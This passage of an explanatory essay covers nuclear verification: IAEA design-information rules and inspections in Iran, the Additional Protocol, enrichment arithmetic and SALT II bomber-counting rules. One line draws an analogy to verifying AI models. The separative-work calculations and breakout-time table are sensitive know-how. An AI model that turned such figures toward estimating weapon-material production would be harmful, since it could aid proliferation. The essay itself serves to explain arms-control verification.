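Iran was building a heavy-water reactor, the IR-40, at Arak. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, without enrichment. Such a reactor is also good at making plutonium. Iran had given the Agency design information about the IR-40 while it was applying the modified code, but in April 2007 it refused to let inspectors verify that information at the site. It argued that the information would not yet have been due under the 1976 rule, so a visit to a plant so far from receiving nuclear material was not justified.

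The Agency replied that Code 3.1 covers when a state must submit a design, not when inspectors may check it. The right to check comes from Article 48 of the safeguards agreement and does not depend on the stage of construction. The Legal Adviser was firmer on this point than on the code, and told the Board that the refusal was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. The Agency therefore had a stronger legal position once it had received a design than while it was waiting for one.

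Without access, the Agency followed the work by satellite. The images showed that construction was continuing, but the Agency also wanted to inspect the hot cells, which are shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive material by remote control. Hot cells can be used to make medical isotopes or to separate plutonium, and satellite images can't show what equipment is inside. The Legal Adviser warned that the refusal of access made it harder to ensure that nobody was building the plant with a route for diverting nuclear material.

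Iran refused again in January and February 2009, according to an IAEA report from that February, but it relented later that year, and inspectors carried out a design check at the reactor on 7 November. Glyn Davies, the American envoy to the IAEA, welcomed an inspection at Arak but told the news agency Trend that, as long as Iran rejected the modified code, access would probably be "ad hoc and last-minute when politically expedient". Such access is a serious problem at a building site, because inspectors who arrive two years late can't see what the builders have covered in the meantime.

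### Fordow

On 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew about the plant, which was at Fordow, near the city of Qom (Iran Watch, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, 2009). Iran's defenders stressed that its letter came before the announcement, and Iran's president called the plant "perfectly legal".

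He would have had a point under the 1976 rule. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011 and had not brought in any nuclear material, so the September 2009 letter was well over a year early. But the letter was roughly two years late under the modified code, even by Iran's own dates.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2009) describes the inspectors' visit on 26 and 27 October. Iran let them into every area, where they photographed the pipework and wiped surfaces to test for uranium particles. The plant had room for 16 cascades, about 3,000 centrifuges in all. The pipes, cables and mounting pads were in place, but no centrifuges had been installed. The inspectors confirmed that the plant matched the design Iran had just submitted.

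The dispute was about when Iran decided to build the plant. Iran said it feared a military attack on Natanz and wanted a reserve plant. It said its atomic energy organisation received the site, an existing protected centre, in the second half of 2007, and that construction of the plant began then. That would put the decision after Iran suspended the modified code in March 2007. But the Agency had commercial satellite images showing construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told it that design work had begun in 2006. If those governments were right, Iran broke the modified code when even Iran accepted that the code applied.

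The images of tunnel digging could not establish when Iran decided to put centrifuges there, so the Agency asked to interview the project manager and the designers and to see the original engineering drawings. It also said that the answer would not change its finding, because Iran could not lawfully have suspended the code and a decision in late 2007 therefore required notice at that time. The Board agreed in a November 2009 resolution, which the United Nations (2009) circulated.

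Fordow passed its design check, but the Agency reported that Iran's late declaration reduced its confidence that no other hidden plants were under construction. It asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any. The modified code had not given inspectors early access to Fordow, but once the plant was revealed, the Board could cite a violation of the code without having to show what the plant was for.

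Iran did not return to the code for long after the violation. In February 2024 the Agency found that Iran had again failed to report a new plant in time, this one a power reactor near Darkhovin on which work had already begun, according to FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024). FDD, a Washington advocacy group, had seen the Agency's confidential report.

### Planning for inspection on paper

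Early notice is most useful if somebody acts on it while the design can still change. The IAEA calls this safeguards by design. Whitlock (2024), in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, describes it as a voluntary practice that adds no new obligations and only moves the discussion about inspection earlier.

Most of the changes to the building are small. A camera needs a mounting, a power supply, a data cable, enough light and a clear view. Before construction, a designer can add these to the drawings. In a finished reactor, the cable may need a new hole through a thick containment wall, and the safety regulator would have to approve it. A designer can also reduce the number of openings large enough for a container of spent fuel, so that the Agency needs fewer cameras and seals. If the racks in the storage pool leave the top of each fuel assembly visible, an inspector can read its serial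 number without asking the operator to move it.

In plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder, the most valuable changes are to the measuring points. Correcting these late can be expensive, as the repair of Rokkasho's input tank was. It is hard to establish how much money early planning saves in general, because nobody builds the same plant both with and without it.

The IAEA has published a seven-part series of guidance, including *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*, that covers every stage of the fuel cycle from first plans to decommissioning. In a summary for industry and governments, the Agency advises designers to consult its specialists early and to consider safeguards together with safety and security, because the three can conflict. For example, a door locked to keep thieves out may also be a fire exit. The Agency also advises customers to mention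 safeguards when they order a plant, and regulators to raise the subject before they license one.

All of this is advice. Mayhew (2024) notes in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors* that the IAEA can't enforce the practice, that the burden falls on industry, and that its application to particular types of plant is not well understood. A set of IAEA conference slides lists the reasons. Designers have best practices for safeguards, but no document of engineering requirements to work from. Many of the companies are small and new to the industry. Safety and cost determine the design, and designers consider safeguards towards the end. Some companies hesitate to share detailed drawings early, for commercial reasons.

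Many designers work in nuclear-weapon states, where IAEA safeguards usually concern them only if they expect to export. This also leaves a gap in modified Code 3.1, which applies to the state that builds a reactor, from the moment it decides to build. If that state is buying a finished design from abroad, the vendor may have settled the layout years earlier, so the IAEA receives notice when changes are already expensive.

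The problem is most pressing for small modular reactors, which companies hope to make in factories and sell in large numbers to many countries. Whether a layout is easy or hard to inspect, it would be repeated in every unit. Some of the designs also don't suit the usual inspection methods. Inspectors at an ordinary reactor count fuel assemblies, which are a few metres long and individually numbered. Some of the new reactors would use thousands of fuel balls the size of a tennis ball, or fuel dissolved in molten salt, which has no items to count.

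The IAEA is now working on this with several governments and their designers. South Korea's SMART100 was set to be the first small modular reactor whose developers formally submit a safeguards report on the design to the IAEA, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design*. SMART100 is a fairly easy case because it is water-cooled. A report on a molten-salt design would be more informative.

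### A reactor redesigned to make less plutonium

Safeguards by design makes a plant easier to inspect without limiting what the plant can do. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers went further by changing the design of the reactor at Arak.

The original IR-40 was to produce 40 megawatts of heat from natural uranium, which is more than 99 percent uranium-238. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron soon turns into plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this kind makes a little under a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Over 250 days at full power, that comes to about 9 kilograms, slightly more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

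Annex I of the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped the rebuilt reactor at 20 megawatts and specified fuel enriched to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235. In the attached conceptual design, the core would contain about 850 grams of plutonium-239 at the end of a 250-day cycle, roughly 78 percent of all the plutonium in it. The total is therefore about 1.1 kilograms, an eighth of the original output. Halving the power accounts for a factor of two, and the fuel accounts for the rest. It has about five times as much uranium-235 as natural uranium, so more of the neutrons split uranium-235 and fewer are absorbed by uranium-238.

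At that rate, Iran would have needed to run the reactor continuously for about five years to make 8 kilograms. The plutonium would also have been lower quality, since weapon designers prefer at least 93 percent plutonium-239, although the IAEA counts both grades as usable in a bomb. Iran also agreed to send all spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor operated.

New fuel alone would have been a weak limit, because Iran could have gone back to natural uranium if it still had the original reactor vessel. The deal therefore required Iran to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the heavy water and the fuel tubes, and fill its openings with concrete so that the IAEA could verify that it was unusable. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had done this.

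The concrete made it impractical to reuse that vessel, but Iran could still make another. In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on Iranian television that Iran had bought a second set of the tubes. He said Iran had not told the other side, which would have wanted concrete in those too. If he was telling the truth, the inspectors had correctly verified the destruction of one set of parts while a spare set existed elsewhere. Iran would still have needed to build a vessel around the tubes, install it and make natural-uranium fuel. Regular design checks would probably have revealed this work if Iran let the inspectors in. The reactor had not started operating when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

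## What a verified design leaves open: undeclared sites and plants that can be rearranged

As Salehi's claim about the spare tubes suggests, even a flawless check leaves two gaps. The state may have other plants that it never declared, and it may later rearrange a declared plant to make something else. The IAEA has developed ways to narrow both gaps, but it can no longer use most of them in Iran.

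### Iraq in 1991 and Natanz in 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed its IAEA inspections. Inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and checked the fuel of two research reactors, some of which was highly enriched uranium. On their last visit before the war, in November 1990, they accounted for all of the fuel.

Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method that the United States had abandoned after the 1940s and that few outsiders expected anyone to revive. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the ones inspectors visited, but routine inspections gave them access only to the agreed strategic points. The Agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never used that power to visit an undeclared site.

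After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel that inspectors were counting and make a bomb before the next inspection was due. Allied bombing in January 1991 halted the work. The inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but by then Iraq might already have had a bomb.

In August 2002, an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. Until then the Agency had been inspecting a research reactor in Tehran, some very small reactors at Isfahan and the power reactor under construction at Bushehr. When the Agency's Director General visited Natanz in February 2003, he saw a pilot plant with more than a hundred centrifuges and underground halls meant for about 50,000. None of this contradicted any design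 that inspectors had verified. Iran argued that it had not been late in declaring the plant, because the old 180-day deadline had not yet arrived.

Iran said it had developed its centrifuges without ever testing them with uranium. The inspectors doubted this, because it would have been a remarkable feat of engineering, and asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had done the development. Iran put them off for months and renovated the building in the meantime. The samples they took in August 2003 still contained particles of highly enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted to testing centrifuges with uranium there, which it should have reported.

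The particles were less useful for showing who had enriched the uranium. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand parts bought abroad. In 2005, after comparing the particles with parts from Pakistan, the Agency concluded that the evidence on balance supported Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched ones.

### The Additional Protocol

Iraq prompted the IAEA to write the Model Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts such a protocol must declare more and give inspectors wider access. Iran had not signed one when the exiles announced Natanz.

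Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a state mostly declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. It doesn't have to report a workshop that makes centrifuge rotors, because the workshop handles no uranium. Under an additional protocol, it must report the workshop, along with its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research even where no nuclear material is involved, its exports of specified equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site, which at Tuwaitha would have included the ones the inspectors never entered.

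A false declaration is harder to keep up when it has to agree with many others. If one country reports selling vacuum pumps to another, the Agency can ask the buyer where the pumps are. If a workshop has made 2,000 rotors and the declared plants contain 1,200, someone has to account for the other 800.

The wider access rights are called complementary access. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site for an inspection or a design check. They can look around, take radiation measurements and wipe surfaces to collect particles. The Agency may also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state has never declared. If the state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency without delay, for instance by offering a location nearby.

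These rights do not let inspectors search the country freely. The protocol bars the Agency from checking every declaration mechanically, and at most places away from nuclear sites inspectors need a specific question or inconsistency to resolve. They also need some idea of where to go, which usually comes from satellite images, trade records and other governments' intelligence, much as it came from the exile group in 2002.

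Iran's record gives some idea of how long this can take. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* summarises the Agency's May 2025 findings on four places where Iran had done nuclear work or kept nuclear material without declaring it. The Agency found clear evidence of violations but none of a current secret programme. Much of the activity dated from the early 2000s. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) recounts that the Agency had by then been investigating undeclared Iranian activities for over two decades, with a pause from 2015 to 2018.

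More than 140 states have an additional protocol in force. For these states, the Agency can, after enough work, conclude that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. For states without a protocol, it can normally vouch only for the material they have declared. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021.

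### Why a fuel plant can make weapon material

The Additional Protocol does less about plants that can be rearranged, a problem that is greatest at enrichment plants. A typical reactor needs uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. To reach the higher enrichment, an operator can connect the cascades differently or feed the plant's product through it again without changing the pipes.

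Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The calculation starts from a value function, where x is the fraction of uranium-235 in a batch:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. An enrichment plant takes in F kilograms of feed and splits it into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of depleted leftovers, called tails. If their uranium-235 fractions are f, p and t, the work is

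P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

and the amount of feed follows from counting uranium-235 atoms on both sides: F = P(p − t)/(f − t).

To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with tails of 0.3 percent, the plant needs 218.2 kilograms of feed and discards 217.2 kilograms as tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the total is about 193 separative work units.

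If the operator starts with uranium already at 5 percent, where V is 2.650, making the same product takes 19.1 kilograms of it and 55.6 more units of work. So 71 percent of the work was done by the time the uranium was fit for a reactor. Starting from 60 percent takes only 1.5 kilograms and 4.5 units, so about 98 percent of the work was already done.

The table scales this up to uranium enriched to 90 percent and containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. The last column assumes 3,000 centrifuges, about as many as Iran planned for Fordow. It also assumes that each does one unit of work a year, a round figure for Iran's first centrifuge model.

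| Starting material | Amount needed | Share of work already done | Work remaining (units) | Time for 3,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 | 21 months |
| 5 percent | 530 kg | 71% | 1,540 | 6 months |
| 20 percent | 126 kg | 90% | 513 | 2 months |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 98% | 126 | 15 days |

These times leave out days lost to changing pipes, filling the machines and fixing breakdowns. But an operator in a hurry can save work by wasting uranium. If it stops extracting uranium-235 from the leftovers once they fall to 20 percent, the last step from 60 percent takes half as much work, about 1 percent of the total, and uses 49 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium instead of 42.

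The early steps of enrichment take most of the work because they remove most of the unwanted atoms. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove roughly 860 of the others to reach 5 percent, about 130 more to reach 60 percent, and only about four more to reach 90 percent.

A verified design therefore limits how much enrichment a plant can do in a year, but hardly limits what the enrichment is for. A centrifuge plant is like the submarine tube with the bolted lid in this respect. Changing the pipes is at least physical work that inspectors may notice, while altering an AI model generally isn't.

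### Watching how the plant is used

The IAEA makes up for this by checking how the plant is used as well as how it is laid out. Inspectors visit the cascade halls unannounced, weigh the cylinders of uranium going in and out, measure the uranium's enrichment, and wipe surfaces near the pipes to collect samples.

On an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, inspectors saw that Iran had connected two cascades in a way substantially different from what it had declared. Samples from about the same time contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although the plant's declared limit was 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations while it was adjusting the process, and the Agency later said it had no further questions about the particles. The inspectors could see the new connections, but they needed the samples to find out how highly the uranium had been enriched.

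Inspectors can get the answer sooner from an enrichment monitor, which sits on a pipe and counts the gamma rays from uranium-235. Other sensors record the pressure and temperature of the gas, which the monitor uses to calculate the total amount of uranium. The ratio of the two is the enrichment, which the monitor measures continuously. The IAEA began using such a monitor at Natanz in January 2016, at the start of the nuclear deal. The monitor measures only the gas in its own pipe, so inspectors still have to confirm that no other pipe bypasses it.

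The deal also limited Iran to a stock of about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, and allowed it to run 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. By the same arithmetic as in the table, one bomb would have taken about 740 kilograms of uranium at that level, so the permitted stock was a little over a quarter of that amount. Starting from natural uranium, the permitted centrifuges would have needed about a year to enrich enough for one bomb.

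Those limits gave the inspections time to work. The Agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month. That is quick compared with a year of enrichment, but too slow for catching a state that holds uranium enriched to 60 percent and can finish enriching it in two weeks, even if the instruments work perfectly and the inspectors keep to schedule.

### How the Agency lost track in Iran

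When Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol in February 2021, it also ended the extra monitoring it had accepted in the nuclear deal. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the declared uranium, but Iran shut them out of the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) warned in November 2021 that inspectors had become less able to detect the diversion of equipment to undeclared plants. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras.

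The first gap widened when the Agency could no longer monitor the workshops. While it could count every centrifuge from the factory to the cascade, a secret plant would have needed a secret factory too. Once the count stopped, Iran could have set machines aside for another site without causing a mismatch at the declared plants, and nobody outside Iran knows whether it did.

Iran was also enriching more uranium, and to higher levels. By mid-June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. That is up to ten times the amount the Agency counts as enough for one bomb. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms, and the Agency estimated the rest from the plants' past operating records. The Agency still had good knowledge of the uranium at that point, although its information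 about the centrifuges was already more than four years old.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the plant was already built and would start enriching as soon as the centrifuges were in place. The Agency asked for immediate access to examine and verify the design, and Iran agreed to a visit on 13 June.

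Israel attacked that morning. Over the next 12 days it bombed several Iranian nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States struck three. The Agency called off the visit and by the end of the month decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

Inspectors resumed work at the Bushehr power reactor in August 2025, and by the following February they had visited every plant that had not been bombed, except a power reactor in the early stages of construction. Iran gave them no access to the bombed plants, which matter most, and did not report what had happened to the uranium there. An agreement on procedures, signed in Cairo in September 2025, lasted until 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution and Iran declared the agreement terminated.

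The Agency kept watching by satellite. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The Agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. The report is dated 27 February 2026. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more until a visit to Bushehr in June.

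In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council was unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China had both voted against the report and each has a veto. Iran's ambassador told the Board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", and Iran's president offered inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The Agency has repeatedly said that no technical obstacle keeps its inspectors out. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at Bushehr.

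Iran has declared the new plant at Isfahan, but the Agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Agency's November 2026 report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the plant inside the tunnel complex, and diplomats told Reuters the same. In February 2026 Iran said that this plant, too, had come under attack. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western governments complained that the Agency had not been able to review the design information either. Without the design information or the exact location, inspectors cannot check whether the plant matches its declared design.

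Iran's refusal breaches its safeguards agreement, which it has no right to suspend. Still, supporters of the bombing have to weigh the harm it did to verification. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew best, and it ended the measurements that had let the rest of the world know, to within a few kilograms, how much uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran had.

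### Rebuilding a verified baseline

A baseline is a description of plants and stocks that inspectors have confirmed and can measure later changes against. To rebuild one in Iran, the IAEA has asked for a special report on all the enriched uranium and new design questionnaires for the bombed plants. Inspectors would then check both on site. For the new Isfahan plant, the IAEA offered to start with the paperwork in Tehran, if that was easier, and then visit the site.

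The uranium will be hard to count. Some may lie under collapsed tunnels, some may have leaked from broken containers, and some may have been moved before or after the strikes. If inspectors recover 380 of the 440.9 kilograms, they will have to decide whether the missing 60 or so, more than enough for a bomb, is in the rubble or in another building. In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials who had negotiated with Iran told Furlong that success would depend on the scale, scope and degree of access.

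The Agency has already had to establish a baseline late in a programme's life, in South Africa. The country built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. It opened its sites and handed over years of operating records from its enrichment plant. Inspectors used the records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and found the result consistent with South Africa's declaration. Even with this help, the Agency did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

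The same exercise failed in North Korea for lack of cooperation. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The Agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times over a number of years, so it probably had more plutonium than it declared. Inspectors asked to see two waste sites that could have resolved the discrepancy. North Korea refused, and the Agency has never established how much plutonium the country had made by then.

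In Iran, inspectors would have a good starting figure for the uranium, but they have none for the centrifuges made since February 2021. They would have to reconstruct years of production from purchase records, factory logs and interviews, then compare the total with the machines in the declared plants, many of which are now wreckage. The IAEA says it can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared sites until Iran applies the Additional Protocol. The Agency asked Iran in its November 2026 report for "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

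## Visible differences tied to function: bombers from SALT II to START I

The IAEA can't rebuild its baseline in Iran without sending people into the plants. Under SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't visit each other's sites at all, so each used satellite photographs to judge what the other's aircraft could do.

This was difficult because one airframe could do several jobs. The Soviet Union used the Myasishchev bomber, known in the West as the Bison, both as a bomber and as a tanker that refuelled other aircraft in flight. It also hunted submarines with the Tu-142, a close relative of its Tu-95 bomber, the Bear. The United States was preparing to arm some of its B-52s with long-range cruise missiles while the rest would still carry bombs. Satellite images show only the outside of an aircraft, and a tanker may differ from a bomber mainly in having fuel tanks where the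 bombs would go.

Under SALT II, how an aircraft counted depended on its job. The treaty text, in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, allowed each side 2,400 strategic weapons, mostly missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Within that total, each side could have a combined 1,320 bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres and launchers for missiles with MIRVs (multiple warheads that can each go to a different target). A tanker ideally did not count at all, a bomber with ordinary bombs counted against the larger limit, and a bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted against both.

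### The wording of the rule

Article II named the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tu-95 and Myasishchev as heavy bombers. Every aircraft of those types counted unless it had "functionally related observable differences" (FRODs) indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission.

To identify a functionally related observable difference, the analyst compares the aircraft with a counted version of the same type instead of judging it alone. The difference has to be observable, and the agreed statements required that national technical means could verify it. The owner could help with "cooperative measures", which might be as simple as parking the aircraft in the open. The difference also has to be functionally related, meaning it affects whether the aircraft can carry out the mission.

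Smooth skin where an aircraft's bomb bay doors would be is a difference that is both observable and related to function. A white stripe on the tail is observable but doesn't affect whether the aircraft can drop bombs, while cutting the bomb-release wires does affect this but can't be seen by satellite. The treaty required only that the difference "indicate" what the aircraft could do, so a photograph of the smooth skin supports an inference about what is underneath but doesn't prove it.

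The rule also made the owner responsible for showing the difference, because an analyst who could not tell whether an aircraft was a tanker or a bomber was entitled to count it as a bomber. The owner then lost a place under the limit, and so had a reason to make the difference plain, even though ambiguity usually helps whoever has something to hide.

A weaker version of the test applied to the four existing types. An aircraft could avoid counting as a cruise-missile carrier if it had any "externally observable differences" from the carriers, and the rule did not mention function. Negotiators probably had little choice, because a B-52 that had not yet been converted for cruise missiles could still be converted, and no feature of its airframe could have truthfully shown that it was incapable of carrying them.

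### Tankers, submarine hunters and the Backfire

In SALT II, the Soviet Union promised to give its 31 Bison tankers functionally related observable differences of its own choosing within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, so the six months never formally began.

*The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, put the number of Bisons converted to tankers at 45 to 50 and warned that the Soviet Union could turn them back into bombers. The treaty required a difference tied to function because of this risk of reconversion. A tanker without a bomb bay would need major work before it could serve as a bomber again. By 1980, American photo analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center were on the fifth in a series of reports on activities related to the arms talks, with sections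 on the Backfire, the Bear and the Bison.

The two sides agreed to regard the Tu-142 as a separate type for as long as it kept its "current configuration" as an anti-submarine aircraft. They exempted it from the FROD test and added that this set no precedent. The agreement kept the Tu-142 out of the count without anyone having to identify a feature that prevented it from bombing a city.

The rule did not help with the Backfire, the Soviet Tu-22M, because a FROD distinguishes two versions of a type and the governments disagreed about the type as a whole. The Soviet Union called the Backfire a medium-range bomber that did not belong in the talks. American officials at first argued that it could hit targets in the United States by flying high and slow from forward bases and landing in a third country. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it counted.

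The dispute was about the Backfire's range, which a photograph can't show. Range depends on fuel, weapons load, altitude and speed, and American estimates ran from 3,500 to 6,000 miles, according to the Heritage Foundation. Satellites supplied much of the data, but CIA and military analysts argued for years over how much fuel the aircraft could hold, according to The Space Review. Photographs also showed a refuelling probe above the nose. A probe is observable and functional, but it is small, and a mechanic could presumably remove and refit it. The Heritage Foundation argued that the dispute over range would be irrelevant if the Soviet Union had enough tankers.

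The two governments settled the Backfire question outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental range, by in-flight refuelling or any other means, and would not increase its production rate. He confirmed a ceiling of 30 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' record, and Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty. The production limit was probably the easiest of these promises to monitor from outside, since finished aircraft have to leave the factory.

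START I later left less room for this kind of argument. Under the definition in the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, a bomber counted as heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 kilometres with full fuel tanks, 7,500 kilograms of weapons and no refuelling. If its outline seen from above covered more than 310 square metres, it also counted as heavy unless its owner could satisfy the other side that it was not. A satellite can measure that outline, although it is a crude stand-in for range. The Backfire stayed outside the limits of START I, again with a separate Soviet promise about its numbers and refuelling.

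### Counting every missile by the best one tested

Often there is no visible difference. A missile with one warhead may look the same from above as a missile with six, and each sits in a closed silo. SALT II used type-counting rules for these cases. *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards* summarises them in the slogans "look alike, count alike" and "once tested MIRVed, all counted MIRVed".

Under the rules, if either side had flight-tested a missile type with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, regardless of what it actually carried. The Soviet RS-18, which the United States called the SS-19, had flown both with a single warhead and with six, so every RS-18 counted as MIRVed. If a type of silo had launched a MIRVed missile in development or testing, every silo of that type also went into the MIRVed total, apart from those used for tests and training. The Soviet Union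 also agreed to count as MIRVed all of its ICBM launchers in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas, where silos for missiles with and without MIRVs were hard to tell apart.

The same logic applied to cruise missiles. If one missile flew beyond 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as long-range. When negotiators limited the average number of cruise missiles per bomber on each side, they assumed that each bomber carried the most that any bomber of its type was equipped to carry.

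Counting tests makes sense because the other side can follow them with radar, ships and radio receivers, and because a military is unlikely to rely heavily on a weapon it has never flown. A missile can go through the manoeuvre of aiming and releasing a warhead without releasing one. SALT II capped the number of these manoeuvres in a test at the largest number of warheads it allowed for that type of missile. START I counted each manoeuvre without a release as another warhead tested, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

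The disadvantage is that the rules overcount. If an owner puts single warheads on a missile type tested with MIRVs, the rules count warheads that don't exist. An owner can also hold back a capability by never testing it, and the rules then don't count it. In SALT II, the rules did not cover the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three. The treaty barred tests with more than seven, and the United States also promised to deploy no more than three, which Soviet satellites could not verify.

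Under type counting, every aircraft or launcher of a type counts at the type's greatest known capability, but the owner can exclude individual ones by making them visibly different. SALT II applied this to silos too. If a side built or substantially altered launchers after the treaty took effect, it had to make the ones without MIRVs distinguishable from the outside.

### How functional were the strakelets?

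The United States needed such a difference for the B-52G. In October 1981 the Air Force planned to put cruise missiles on 105 of these aircraft and leave 67 without, according to *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Without a visible difference, all 172 would have counted as cruise-missile carriers once the first was converted.

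Although the treaty was unratified, the United States at first kept to the limit of 1,320 by dismantling old Poseidon submarines to make room for each new batch of cruise-missile bombers, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported. A Poseidon submarine had 16 tubes, so counting 67 bombers that carried no cruise missiles would have used up the room of about four submarines. The United States went over the limit in November 1986, when the 131st converted B-52 landed at its base in Texas. Reporters and the Soviet Union could both name the aircraft that broke the limit, which suggests that the counting worked.

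For the visible difference, the Air Force chose the strakelet, a smooth fairing where the front edge of the wing meets the fuselage. Crews fitted it to each B-52G during conversion.

Strakelets housed enlarged air inlets that cooled the aircraft's electronics, including the systems that supported the cruise missiles. Unlike a stripe of paint, they therefore served a practical purpose on a converted B-52G.

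But the strakelets were only loosely tied to function. A FROD is supposed to show that aircraft outside the count can't perform the mission, whereas the bare wing root of an unconverted B-52G showed only that it had no strakelets. To cheat, the Air Force would have had to install the missile equipment without the strakelets and either cool the electronics another way or accept less cooling, which would have been inconvenient for engineers but hardly a barrier. Soviet analysts would have had to rely on other signs, such as missile pylons under the wings or an unusual stay at a conversion plant.

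GAO took a similar view of the strakelets' purpose. The Air Force also intended to put them on all 96 B-52Hs, for $35 million, or about $365,000 an aircraft. Air Force engineers confirmed that the B-52H didn't need the extra cooling. Its larger turbofan engines already made it look different from other B-52s, as the Soviet Union had acknowledged during the talks. Since every B-52H was going to carry cruise missiles, there would be no unconverted ones to confuse them with. GAO suggested that if the aircraft needed any sign, a special marking might be enough.

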